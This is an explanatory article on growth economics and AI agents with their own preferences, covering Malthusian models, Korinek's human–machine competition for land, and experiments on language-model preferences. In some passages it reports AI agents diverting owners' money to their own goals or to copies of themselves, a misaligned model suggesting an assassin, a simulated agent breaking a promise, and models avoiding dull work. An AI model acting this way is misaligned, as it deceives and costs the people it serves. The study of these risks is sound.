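# Economic growth, markets and human income when AI systems have preferences of their own

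## How growth models treat machines as factors of production

Growth economics studies why an economy's output rises over time and who receives the income from it. Economists have recently used its models to study what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) could do most or all human work. Nearly all of these models treat AI systems as equipment that people own, with the output going to people. A smaller literature starts with AI agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue goals and use up resources in doing so. An AI agent has preferences of its own if its goals are not simply those of its owner or user. Such an agent might earn money, hold property, buy electricity and chips, and pay for copies of itself. In an economy with many of these agents, output could grow for a long time without human incomes growing too. Whether this would happen depends on fairly specific assumptions,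 most of which are easier to see in the ordinary models, where machines have no preferences.

### What inputs earn

A production function is a formula that gives total output Y for any combination of inputs, or factors of production. The simplest is Y = F(K, L), where K is capital (machines, buildings) and L is labour. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output.

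The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held constant. In a competitive market, an input earns its marginal product. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the field, explains that a rival firm will outbid anyone who pays a worker less than the worker's marginal product, and no firm will keep a worker who costs more. Under constant returns to scale, these payments add up to total output. The fraction that goes to workers is the labour share, which has stayed roughly constant in industrial countries for as long as economists have been able to measure it well.

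The rule has no floor. If a worker's marginal product falls below the price of food, so does the wage.

Inputs also differ in whether people can make more of them. Machines and factories are reproducible, and so are workers over generations. Land is a fixed factor because its supply cannot grow. Rent is the income a fixed factor earns for its owner, and it tends to rise as more of the other inputs are used on the same land.

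### Malthus's mechanism

Thomas Malthus, writing in England around 1800, combined a fixed factor with a population that grows when it can. Let T be land, N the number of people, and

Y = T^α N^(1−α),

where α is the fraction of output that landowners receive as rent. Take α = 1/2. Doubling the population multiplies output by the square root of two, a rise of 41%. Twice as many people now share it, so output per head falls by 29%. The wage falls by 29% as well, while the rent on each acre goes up by 41%.

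Population also responds to income. The subsistence cost is the amount each person must consume for the population just to replace itself. As long as workers earn more than that, their numbers grow and the wage falls until it equals the subsistence cost, which is the Malthusian outcome. Better technology raises the wage only temporarily. If a new plough doubles what any given land and labour can produce, wages double at first, but the population then quadruples (with α = 1/2) and the wage returns to its original level.

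Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes that in the pre-industrial economy humans were the reproducible input, land was the scarce one, and one human more or less made little economic difference. With industrialisation, technology improved quickly, capital became the input that accumulated, and labour, which grows slowly, became the bottleneck. Average wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold.

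Now suppose that every input can be reproduced. In the textbook case, Y = AK, each machine yields A units of output a year however many machines there already are, because no input is in fixed supply. If people save a fraction s of output and build machines with it, the stock of machines grows at the rate sA for ever. With A = 0.5 and half of output saved, the stock grows by 25% a year before wear and tear. Korinek thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a human can, would combine with good robots to push the economy towards this case by making labour reproducible.

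Korinek lists land, energy and raw materials as inputs that could stay scarce. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an NBER summary of his research, he writes that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. That would hurt people who live on wages, because their pay would buy less food and housing.

### AI as capital and AI as labour

The mildest way to add AI to a growth model is to make capital more productive and change nothing else. This has small effects and, somewhat counterintuitively, raises labour's share of income. Capital and labour are complements today, meaning the scarcer of the two limits output, so better machines make labour more of a bottleneck.

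The effects become large once machines can replace workers. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When the elasticity is above one, capital can drive growth without additional labour. With perfect substitution, output is Y = AK + BL, where B is what one worker produces. As machines accumulate, output grows and labour's share of income, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero.

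The wage, however, is still B. Trammell and Korinek compare the robots to immigrants with the same skills as the natives, who leave wages unchanged once the capital stock has caught up with the larger workforce. If the robots are imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise, because plentiful machines make the work that people do slightly differently more valuable. Workers can therefore be rich even as labour's share of income vanishes. If output grew a thousandfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, total wages would be about seventeen times higher.

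This can go wrong in at least two ways. One is that workers lose capital to robots. Suppose that robots alone make some goods and people using equipment make others. When robots improve, investors shift capital from equipment to robots, and each remaining worker has less to work with. In Trammell and Korinek's version, if equipment receives a third of the income in the human sector, wages rise only if productivity there grows more than half as fast as robot efficiency.

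The other is a fixed factor, and here the survey follows the economist Robin Hanson, whose model resembles Malthus's, with a growing population of machines on limited land. Output can still grow quickly. If land receives 5% of output, technological progress of 1% a year supports output growth of about 20% a year under full automation, compared with roughly 1.5% without it. But a worker who competes with a perfect substitute earns only what it costs to rent a machine that does the same work. In a model without land, the return on machines rises as they become more efficient, and the wage holds. With land, crowding keeps that return down, so each gain in efficiency makes it cheaper to rent a worker's equivalent, and the wage drifts towards zero.

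The table gives their long-run results for the case where all technological progress goes into machines.

| Inputs | Machines as substitutes for labour | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | close, imperfect | keeps accelerating | falls to zero | rise ever faster |
| Capital and labour | perfect | keeps accelerating | falls to zero | stagnate |
| Capital, labour and land | close, imperfect | higher | falls to zero | may rise or fall |
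| Capital, labour and land | perfect | higher | falls to zero | fall to zero |

Their condition for the third row is that wages rise only if the share of output going to inputs other than land exceeds ρ = 1 − 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution. With a land share of 5%, the elasticity must be below 20, so wages would fall only if machines were very nearly perfect replacements for workers. A larger land share lowers this threshold quickly, to two at a share of 50%. Trammell and Korinek put today's share for natural resources below 5%, and note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. So the fixed factor is not binding now, but the worry is that it soon would be in an economy that doubled every few years.

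### Wages can collapse before machines do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the economy during the transition as well as its end state. It divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine would need to perform them. A frontier moves up the ranking over time. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, and only people can do those above it.

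Automation then has two opposing effects on wages. It raises output, which increases the value of the tasks still left to people, but it also squeezes the same number of workers into fewer tasks. Workers keep a premium over machines only while there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the premium disappears when machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, about 91%. In one example, wages climb steeply until around 80% of tasks are automatable, then fall by some 85% while machines still can't do a good part of the work. Someone watching wages in that economy would have had little warning of the drop.

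Saving is what can prevent it, since new capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race under different assumptions:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it.
- If they reach full automation in 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the end, while growth settles at 18% a year. With full automation in five years the collapse comes after about three.
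- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and start to recover around year nine, once the capital stock has caught up.

Korinek and Suh's most important result for an economy of AI agents comes from an extension of their model that adds a fixed factor, such as minerals, which receives 10% of output. In the slow, familiar scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour has permanently lost its premium, even though there are always tasks that only humans can do. The fixed factor lowers the return on new capital, so people stop accumulating it and automation outpaces capital accumulation.

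### What newer work changes

Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in 2025, and it appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. In 2023 they wrote that automating production "typically" speeds up growth and lowers the labour share; in the revision they changed "typically" to "robustly". They point out that full automation does not need a sudden breakthrough. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. They are more cautious about automating research alone, which could produce a growth explosion or only a temporary burst, depending on how fast new ideas get harder to find. They still think little can be said in general about wages. As of 2025, they found no sign in the data that any of this had begun.

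In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers could do every kind of work given enough computation, and that the supply of computation grows without limit. The economy then automates all the work that growth depends on, but may leave some other work to people, perhaps in hospitality and the arts. In both kinds of work, nobody's wage can exceed the value of the computation that would replace them, because at any higher wage employers would switch to computers. Wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

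According to figures in Trammell and Korinek's revision, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months, and at the same pace it would match a human population of eight billion in about eight years. This assumes a low estimate of how much computation a brain performs. Restrepo cites figures up to a thousand times higher, which would add about another eight years.

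Restrepo is nevertheless fairly optimistic about wages. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI, produce as before and earn their old incomes, so total wages in the AGI economy cannot be lower than they used to be. The argument holds if workers are the only scarce input the zone needs. If the zone also needs land, it has to outbid the AGI economy for it, and Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails. He responds that wages and land rents together would still rise, which he considers enough because "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

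### The owner in the model

A great deal depends on that "we", which the other models also assume, usually in a line of the set-up. In Korinek and Suh's model, one representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. It decides how much to consume and how much to invest, and the whole economy runs to maximise the household's satisfaction over time.

With their parameter values, about 20% of output in the long run of the fully automated scenarios replaces worn-out capital, 36% adds new capital and 44% goes to the household as consumption. More than half of output therefore goes into maintaining and multiplying machines. The household owns the machines, and all of this investment is meant to produce consumption for it later. But the physical flows would look the same if the machines were buying these goods for themselves. The term "absorption" covers both cases. It means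 all the output that an entity uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself, whether that output is recorded as consumption or investment. Korinek used the term in a 2018 model in which the economy's output has to sustain both humans and machines.

Most of the literature does not model AI systems with preferences of their own. Trammell and Korinek remarked in 2023 that economists had hardly written about catastrophic risk from AI, partly for the technical reason that existing growth models include no obvious way for faster automation to hurt anyone. The danger that AI safety researchers describe comes from systems that take control of resources to pursue their own goals, but these models treat machines as factors of production, which have no goals. Trammell and Korinek added that growth could continue without humans if such systems took control.

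In the standard models, people own the machines, so the fall of the labour share to zero is a problem of distribution among humans. Korinek's answer is to transfer a small share of the growing output to the workers who lose out. If AI agents instead own themselves and most of the capital, the output that is not paid as wages may not be human income. People would then depend on their wages, on rent from any land and other assets they still held, and on the willingness of others, including AI agents, to respect their ownership of those assets.

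If the machines also have goals, their upkeep becomes a subsistence cost and their number becomes a population. Would that population grow, as Malthus thought human populations would, until each machine earned only enough to keep running? What would humans earn if they had to compete with machines for work and bid against them for land and energy? A production function also doesn't specify what the output consists of. Firms make bread because people with money want it, and it is unclear how much they would make if most spending came from machines, which do not eat. These questions assume that machines can own and buy things, which requires more than intelligence.

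## What makes a machine an economic agent

A chess program can beat every human player, but it buys nothing, and whatever it earns goes to its owner. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, proposed a test of economic agency that looks at what a machine does with resources, and that applies to people in the same way. Textbook economics uses separate words for the two. People consume, supply labour and follow their preferences, while machines receive investment, supply capital services and work as their technology dictates. Korinek treats each pair of terms as two names for one thing. In his model humans and machines are both entities with four properties:

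- An entity absorbs resources, which maintain it, improve it or produce more of its kind.
- It supplies an input to production, such as human or machine labour.
- It behaves as if it had preferences about what it absorbs.
- Its numbers change by a rule that depends on how much each member absorbs.

A population changes each year according to N′ = G(x)N, where N is this year's population, N′ is next year's, x is what each member absorbs, and G is a growth function. An AI system might run on a $20,000 server that lasts four years and uses $3,000 of electricity a year. Replacing the server costs an average of $5,000 a year, so the subsistence cost is $8,000 a year. If each system absorbs that amount, G is 1 and the population stays constant. If each absorbs $10,000, the extra $2,000 buys a tenth of another server, so G is 1.1 and the population grows by 10% a year. For people, x would be food,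 housing and the cost of raising children. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that eating food and absorbing electricity have the same basic economic function.

Computer scientists usually define an agent differently. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the Darden School of Business, describes an intelligent agent as one that acts autonomously, senses its environment, can affect it, and has goals. A share-trading program meets all four criteria. But they omit two things a growth model needs to include: what the program uses up and whether there will be more of it next year.

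### Utility and growth

To "behave as if it had preferences", an agent need only choose consistently. Economists can then write down a utility function, a formula that assigns a higher number to whatever the agent would choose over the alternatives, and describe the agent as maximising utility. They don't need to know what goes on inside it. Korinek adds that the same behaviour can equally well be described as maximising the growth function.

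Suppose an AI agent has $100 to divide between electricity at $1 a unit and chips at $4 a unit, and that its growth is proportional to √(e·c), where e and c are the amounts it buys. It grows fastest if it spends $50 on each, which buys 50 units of electricity and 12.5 chips. A second agent with the same budget has the utility function ln e + ln c and no aim to grow. Its utility rises exactly when √(e·c) rises, so it also spends $50 on each. If the price of chips doubles, both agents buy 6.25 chips instead. An observer who saw only their purchases couldn't tell which agent likes electricity and chips and which is growing as fast as it can.

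The equivalence fails for an entity that spends money on things that don't help it grow. People do this constantly, and in rich countries they have far fewer children than they could afford to feed. Korinek partly addresses this by measuring populations in efficiency units, so that a person or machine that becomes twice as productive counts as two, but this doesn't account for spending that leaves productivity unchanged, such as spending on a holiday. The equivalence may hold better for AI agents. Korinek cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that systems with very different final goals would all have reason to acquire resources. If so, their spending could look like growth for its own sake, whatever their final goals.

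A machine doesn't need to be conscious to be an economic agent. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek imagines an observer from another galaxy who watches people and machines interact and can't tell whether the people control the little black boxes they carry and constantly check, or the boxes control the people. Korinek notes that an entity can absorb resources without consciousness or a soul. A bid for a power contract raises the price of electricity by the same amount whether or not the bidder feels anything. Whether an AI system has experiences that matter morally is a serious question, but these models' predictions about human incomes don't depend on the answer.

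### Horses, viruses and corporations

The definition is broad enough to include a draught horse, which has all four properties: it eats, it pulls a plough, it prefers oats to straw, and the horse population rises or falls with the feed available. But horses never competed with people for income in any meaningful sense, because farmers decided how much they ate and whether they bred. They based those decisions on profit, so when tractors became a cheaper way to do the same work, farmers stopped breeding horses and the population collapsed. A horse's preferences affected the economy mainly by inconveniencing its owner. For a machine's preferences to change where output goes, the machine also needs some control over what it absorbs.

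A computer virus has that control without owning anything. It takes processor time and electricity from the machines it infects, and it spreads as long as each copy infects more than one other computer. A growth function describes it well, although few people would say that a virus wants anything. It usually lacks the second property because it supplies nothing that anyone would pay for, except when criminals rent out the infected computers. Korinek uses viruses to illustrate absorption outside the market, where an entity takes resources without earning them.

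Corporations come closest to meeting the definition. A company owns property, signs contracts, outlives its founders and reinvests its earnings. Korinek calls high-tech corporations "harbingers" of AI agents because they use large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves while shareholders have very limited control. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026), Korinek groups corporations with governments and markets as artificial entities that made large-scale cooperation possible but developed "interests of their own".

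One can object that people make every decision inside a company. An executive who hoards cash instead of paying a dividend may want to run a bigger company, but that preference is the executive's. Korinek also lists some trends that would fit the rise of AI agents, including labour's falling share of income, expensive programmers, the price of land in Silicon Valley and growing savings in the technology sector. These trends are weak evidence of AI agents, because ordinary companies investing for their shareholders would also produce them. Corporations do show that the law can let something other than a person own property and grow.

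### Who decides and who keeps the money

Four situations are easy to confuse, and one purchase is enough to separate them. Say that someone buys $1,000 of computing time.

When an analyst at a firm rents computing time to run a forecasting model, the model is a tool and plays no part in the decision to buy. Nearly all growth economics assumes that AI is a tool in this sense.

When an AI agent buys for a person, such as an analyst who wants a forecast, the agent decides which provider to use and how much to rent. Korinek thinks that the economy is moving quickly from AI that recommends to AI that decides within objectives people set, as in algorithmic trading, and that economists have barely begun to think about AI that decides. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the agent's instructions to a contract, which cannot cover every eventuality, so the agent has to fill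 the gaps. It may fill them badly, and if many agents make the same mistake, prices stop reflecting what people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models to put numbers on a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This is a failure to represent someone else's preferences and doesn't show that the models have any of their own.

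An owned AI whose goals differ from its owner's may spend some of the owner's money on its own goals. Suppose a firm's agent spends $1,000 on computing time when $700 would have been enough, and the extra $300 goes to something its training happened to favour, perhaps needless checks or additional copies of itself. The $300 the firm loses is an agency rent, which is what an agent keeps for itself because its owner cannot fully observe or control it, much as an employee might pad an expense account. Korinek mentions agency rents as one way sufficiently intelligent machines could end up with more than their upkeep.

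Such goals could arise because developers can't be certain what their training has produced. Hadfield and Koh give the example of a language model that researchers trained to write insecure code. After this training, the model also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it had not done before.

Finally, an AI might own property. It would then rent the computing time with money it has earned and may keep, and it could also save the money, lend it, or buy a data centre. AI systems do not at present have legal personality, the status that lets a company own things and sue, so a person or a company would have to hold the assets for the AI.

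Ownership and preferences are separate conditions. If an AI owned a great deal but spent all of it as some person would wish, human wants would still determine what is produced. An AI with goals of its own but no property has only what it can divert from its owner (its agency rent). The previous section ended with an economy in which output grows and human income doesn't. That outcome requires AIs with both property and their own preferences, or agency rents so large that the owners own the AIs in name only.

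### Machine spending in the national accounts

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up final purchases: household consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. In the United States, household consumption has for years been a little over two thirds of the total, and private investment a little under a fifth. Only households, governments and non-profit bodies can consume in this system. Statisticians generally count something a business buys as investment if it lasts more than a year. They treat most other business purchases as intermediate inputs and leave them out of the total, because the price of the final product already includes their cost, as the price of bread includes the cost of flour.

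The electricity that runs a company's AI system counts as an intermediate input, like a bakery's flour, and the chips count as investment. If the AI bought both for itself, their treatment would depend on how statisticians classified the AI. Suppose an AI sells $100 of services to people and spends $60 on electricity and $40 on chips.

| | A company owns the AI | The AI counts as a household |
|---|---|---|
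| Services sold to people, $100 | consumption | consumption |
| Electricity, $60 | intermediate input, left out | consumption |
| Chips, $40 | investment | consumption |
| Total GDP | $140 | $200 |

GDP is 43% higher in the right-hand column, although nothing physical has changed. Chips count as consumption there because statisticians already treat a household's car or computer that way, even though it lasts for years. If they classed the AI as a self-employed business instead, GDP would be $140 again. People consume $100 of services in every version.

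There is no correct answer to whether compute that an AI buys for itself is consumption or investment. It is absorption either way, and the more useful question is how much of total absorption goes to people. GDP is a poor guide to that. A boom in data centres raises GDP, but if AI agents own the data centres and want more of them, the investment may lead only to further investment.

Growth rates also become ambiguous, because statisticians correct for inflation using the prices of some basket of goods. Korinek expects the goods machines use to get cheaper faster than the goods people use, which take more human labour to produce. Suppose incomes rise by 5% in a year when the machines' basket becomes 20% cheaper and the human basket 2% more expensive. Real income has then grown by 31% measured with the machines' basket, but by 3% measured with the human one. The larger the machines' share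 of spending, the closer an official growth rate would be to the higher figure.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a similar point in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, where they answer the objection that very fast growth is unlikely because people want some things, such as therapy or championship chess, only from other people, and these will hold back growth in total output. In their model, prices reflect what consumers value, so GDP is proportional to consumers' utility. If people insist on human providers for a quarter of all tasks, and other goods are very poor substitutes for these, unlimited supplies of everything else raise output only eightfold. If the share is a tenth and substitution is somewhat easier, which they consider more realistic, output rises about 3,000-fold.

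Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that humans would set all the prices. If AI systems can own property and decide what to consume, gross world product will reflect their preferences too, and they may not want human therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu see this as one more reason to expect fast growth. It also means that world output could multiply while the part that people value barely changed.

### Do language models choose consistently?

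Researchers have tested in several ways whether current AI systems behave as if they had preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 possible states of the world and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. In one, the model receives a pet parrot, and in another, AI systems gain the legal right to own property. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, sampled repeatedly, and then fitted a utility to every outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model picks x over y is then

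P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are one unit apart and both variances are a half, the model picks x 84% of the time.

A model that chose at random would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, picking x over y, y over z, and z over x. The largest models did so in fewer than 1%. When these models could answer freely, for instance about which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. As a rough check on whether models value their own proliferation, Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much each would help an AI replicate systems like itself. Models' utilities were moderately correlated with these scores, with correlations above 50% for some. That is far from maximising a growth function, and the researchers call this part of the work preliminary.

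Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspect that results like these depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. One of the most widely noticed findings in *Utility Engineering* was that OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar comparisons between 11 countries. It ranked the countries much as before when the scale had no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair when they added that option. They also found, across five models, that trivial changes such as reversing the order of survey answers often moved the results by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

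But a model may choose the neutral answer because it was trained not to take sides. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper about films, defends forced choices on the grounds that they reveal leanings that trained neutrality would hide. It is hard to tell real indifference from trained evasion by asking more questions, because both produce the same answer.

Questions about money give a somewhat clearer picture. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. Every model preferred a portfolio that was better on both counts, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. All 12 were averse to risk, but the estimates of how averse differed by a factor of nearly four. The estimates imply that, given a choice between a 6% return with a standard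 deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) would take the riskier portfolio and Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B) the safer one. A customer who gave no instructions about risk would therefore get a different investment depending on the supplier.

The way options were presented still affected the models' choices. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding an obviously worse third portfolio changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two, though the order of their preferences was fairly stable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a particular trained system, because results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

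Buchanan and Foster also trained a small Llama model towards two levels of risk aversion chosen in advance, and its later choices matched the targets closely, so an owner can evidently install a preference. The trained model satisfies Korinek's third property as well as any other, but its attitude to risk is its owner's and therefore not a preference of its own.

### Will a model work for what it prefers?

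In an economy, preferences matter mostly because they lead people to act. Someone who prefers more money to less will usually work harder for a bonus. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for the same response in seven language models. They first had each model choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of a given nationality or enacting a given policy, and fitted a ranking that correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. By the standards of the earlier studies, these models had very coherent preferences.

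Each model was then told it was entering a competition, for which it wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. If its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

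The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to try hard, the resulting texts won 76.8% of comparisons. The models also responded to the stakes, writing worse when winning would fund something harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts with no cause attached.

These models ranked outcomes consistently, but they put in no more effort when offered outcomes they ranked highly. This is decent evidence against treating a utility function fitted to a model's rankings as a description of what motivates it. It is less conclusive about economic agency in general, because the rewards were hypothetical and would have gone to other people. A model might respond differently to something it could use itself, such as more computing time.

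### Small economies of AI agents

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to the model, and dropped out when it reached zero. The only way to create energy was to solve cybersecurity puzzles, with three available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but nobody told them to trade or cooperate.

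In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers. Thirty of these kept the recipient running for at least another day when it could not otherwise have paid its next daily charge. Over the whole study, borrowers repaid 20 loans from other agents. In a separate trial world without puzzles, agents talked and held elections but never transferred anything.

In half of the main worlds, the election winner decided who got the puzzles, and in the other half the system assigned them at random. Where winners decided, they often gave work to themselves and inequality was higher, but fewer puzzles went unassigned. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, gave all three puzzles to others, and later admitted breaking its promise.

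The agents lived mostly on their starting energy. In the 12 main worlds they earned 944 units, about a quarter of what they used. In Korinek's terms, they absorbed resources, supplied labour and made choices, but earned well below their subsistence cost. The rules also allowed their numbers to fall but not to rise.

The more useful part of the study, for deciding whose goals these were, is a set of variations in which Zhang and Shang removed one element at a time, using four worlds for each:

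- They deleted the sentence that told agents to survive. Agents rescued each other about as often as before, so the rescues did not depend on that instruction.
- They replaced political words such as "leader" with neutral symbols. Agents ran for office at least as often.
- They made energy symbolic, so that an agent with none could carry on. Transfers fell from 41 to 1 and rescues from 12 to none, but agents still fought 89 contested elections and made 36 promises about access to puzzles.

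The environment evidently caused the rescues, since they stopped when energy no longer mattered. The competition for puzzles is harder to explain, because it continued after there was no material reason for it. Training may have disposed the models to get tasks and complete them. Or the set-up may have been enough to prompt competition, since the human writing used to train models includes many stories in which scarce work and an elected office lead to a contest. Four worlds per variation are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

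### Goals that nobody supplied

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice between two tasks, and each model then had to do the task it chose. The models had no instruction to survive and no energy or office to win.

In one experiment, models chose between a job and a version of the same job twice as long. They picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, like converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, even when the output was the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models. A model that only wanted to save effort would pick the shorter version every time, whatever the job.

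In another experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed real questions from Quora with artificial ones designed to elicit the kind of text that models produce when told to write whatever they like. (Of 400 such free essays, 84% were contemplative, often about memory or attention.) Nearly every model preferred the artificial questions to any that people had actually asked. A model would typically choose the most popular category over the least popular 97% of the time. Given a choice of professional work, models tended to prefer technical services and avoid real estate.

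The researchers call many of these preferences emergent, because no developer has an obvious commercial reason to produce a model that avoids dull work. Developers do seem not to have intended them, but their origin is unclear because the researchers had no access to the models before their final training. The models could have learned them from training text, much of which was written by people who dislike dull work. Coherence again depended partly on how the options were presented. On the professional tasks, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, but once the researchers excluded models that mostly chose by position, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Stronger models have since replaced GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable models in the study.

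Still, this is the best evidence so far that a model can have preferences that came from neither the prompt nor the environment, and that its owner would not have chosen. If a firm let such a model pick its own assignments, the tedious ones would pile up, which is a small agency rent. How much a model would give up for more interesting work is unknown, because Wang and colleagues did not require it to give up anything for either option.

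## Humans and machines competing for fixed resources

An AI agent that avoids dull assignments costs its owner a little money, but an agent that spends its earnings on copies of itself could change how many people the economy can support. In 2018, Korinek modeled this effect by taking Malthus's economy, where people multiply on a fixed amount of land, and adding machines that multiply on the same land.

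Korinek has presented the model in several talks but doesn't seem to have published a full paper on it. His June 2025 curriculum vitae still lists *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* as a working paper (Korinek, 2025). The slides give the main results without proofs, but in the simplest version of the model the proofs take only a few lines.

### The set-up

The economy makes one good, which people eat and machines use as fuel and spare parts. Output is

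Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α),

where T is the fixed factor. T could stand for energy, but land is easier to picture. L_h is the number of people and L_m the number of machines, while A_h and A_m measure how much work one person and one machine do in a year. Call the term in brackets E, for total work. The formula simply adds human work to machine work, so no task needs a person. If A_h is 1 and A_m is 4, any machine can replace any four people.

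For their numbers to stay constant, each person must absorb s_h a year and each machine s_m. When both populations are constant, these subsistence costs use up all of output:

s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y.

Many combinations of people and machines satisfy this equation. Korinek's Malthusian frontier consists of the efficient ones, where the economy could support more people only by supporting fewer machines, or the reverse.

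An economy's place on the frontier depends on who gets the income. Work earns the fraction 1−α of output and land earns α. The wage is therefore w = (1−α)A_h Y/E, and a machine earns A_m/A_h times as much. People's wages and rent together must cover their subsistence cost, so if R_h is the rent that goes to people,

L_h = R_h / (s_h − w).

For each person, rent has to make up the difference between the wage and the cost of living. The same formula can be used to calculate the number of machines from their earnings, rent and upkeep. In the textbook Malthusian economy, landlords keep the rent and the wage settles at subsistence, but in Korinek's version people share the rent, so the wage can stay far below subsistence forever.

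### When machines raise the number of people

Suppose that there are only people at first, and that they own all the land. Output is then s_h L_h and total work is A_h L_h, so average output per unit of work is s_h/A_h. One more unit of work adds only 1−α times this average, because it crowds the land a little more. A first machine does A_m units of work, so it adds (1−α)A_m s_h/A_h to output. It absorbs s_m. Something is left over for people if

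(1−α) A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h.

Each ratio measures how much work an entity does per unit of upkeep. A machine whose ratio is only slightly higher than a person's doesn't meet the condition. If land receives half of output, the machine's ratio has to be twice as high as a person's. If land receives 5%, roughly the upper limit that Trammell and Korinek give for natural resources today, it has to be only about 5% higher. Machines need this advantage because people live partly on rent. Even in the economy without machines, an additional person eats more than they add to output, and rent covers the difference. These machines get no rent, so they have to cover their upkeep from work.

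The number of people depends on A_m and s_m only through the ratio A_m/s_m. A chip that halves a machine's electricity bill therefore has the same effect on the number of people as one that doubles the machine's output.

Below the threshold, adding machines only reduces the human population. With A_m = 1, equal upkeep and α = 1/2, each machine on the frontier displaces exactly one person. Above the threshold, the first machines increase the human population, and Korinek calls them symbiotic.

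Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, makes the same point about farm horses before the tractor, and quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human labour would decline as horses had. But humans, unlike horses, can own land, and in this model that matters a great deal.

### An example with numbers

Let α = 1/2 and set T, A_h, s_h and s_m to 1. Output is then the square root of total work. Without machines, the population must satisfy L_h = √L_h, so it is 1 (the unit could be a billion people). Each person earns half the subsistence cost in wages and the other half in rent.

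Now let A_m = 4, which is above the threshold of 2, and let people own all the land. Adding machines helps people until the last machine just earns its upkeep. At that point:

- Each machine earns 1 from its work. A person does a quarter as much and earns 1/4.
- A wage of 1/(2√E) equals 1/4 when total work E is 4, so output is 2 and rent is 1.
- The rent has to give each person another 3/4, so it supports 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 people.
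- People do 4/3 units of the work. Machines do the other 8/3, which takes 2/3 of a machine.

The population has grown by a third, but total wages have fallen from 1/2 to 1/3 while rent has doubled from 1/2 to 1. People do well in this example because they own land. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, Korinek (2018) gives the general result that irreproducible factors such as land ultimately earn all the surplus from worker-replacing technology, and workers are hurt.

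If machines own all the land instead, there are 4 machines and no people. Output is 4, and each machine gets half its upkeep from work and half from rent. A person could earn only 1/8 of what it costs to live. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs people to buy its products, since machines produce and use everything. In a recent lecture, he said again that an economy could run entirely "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

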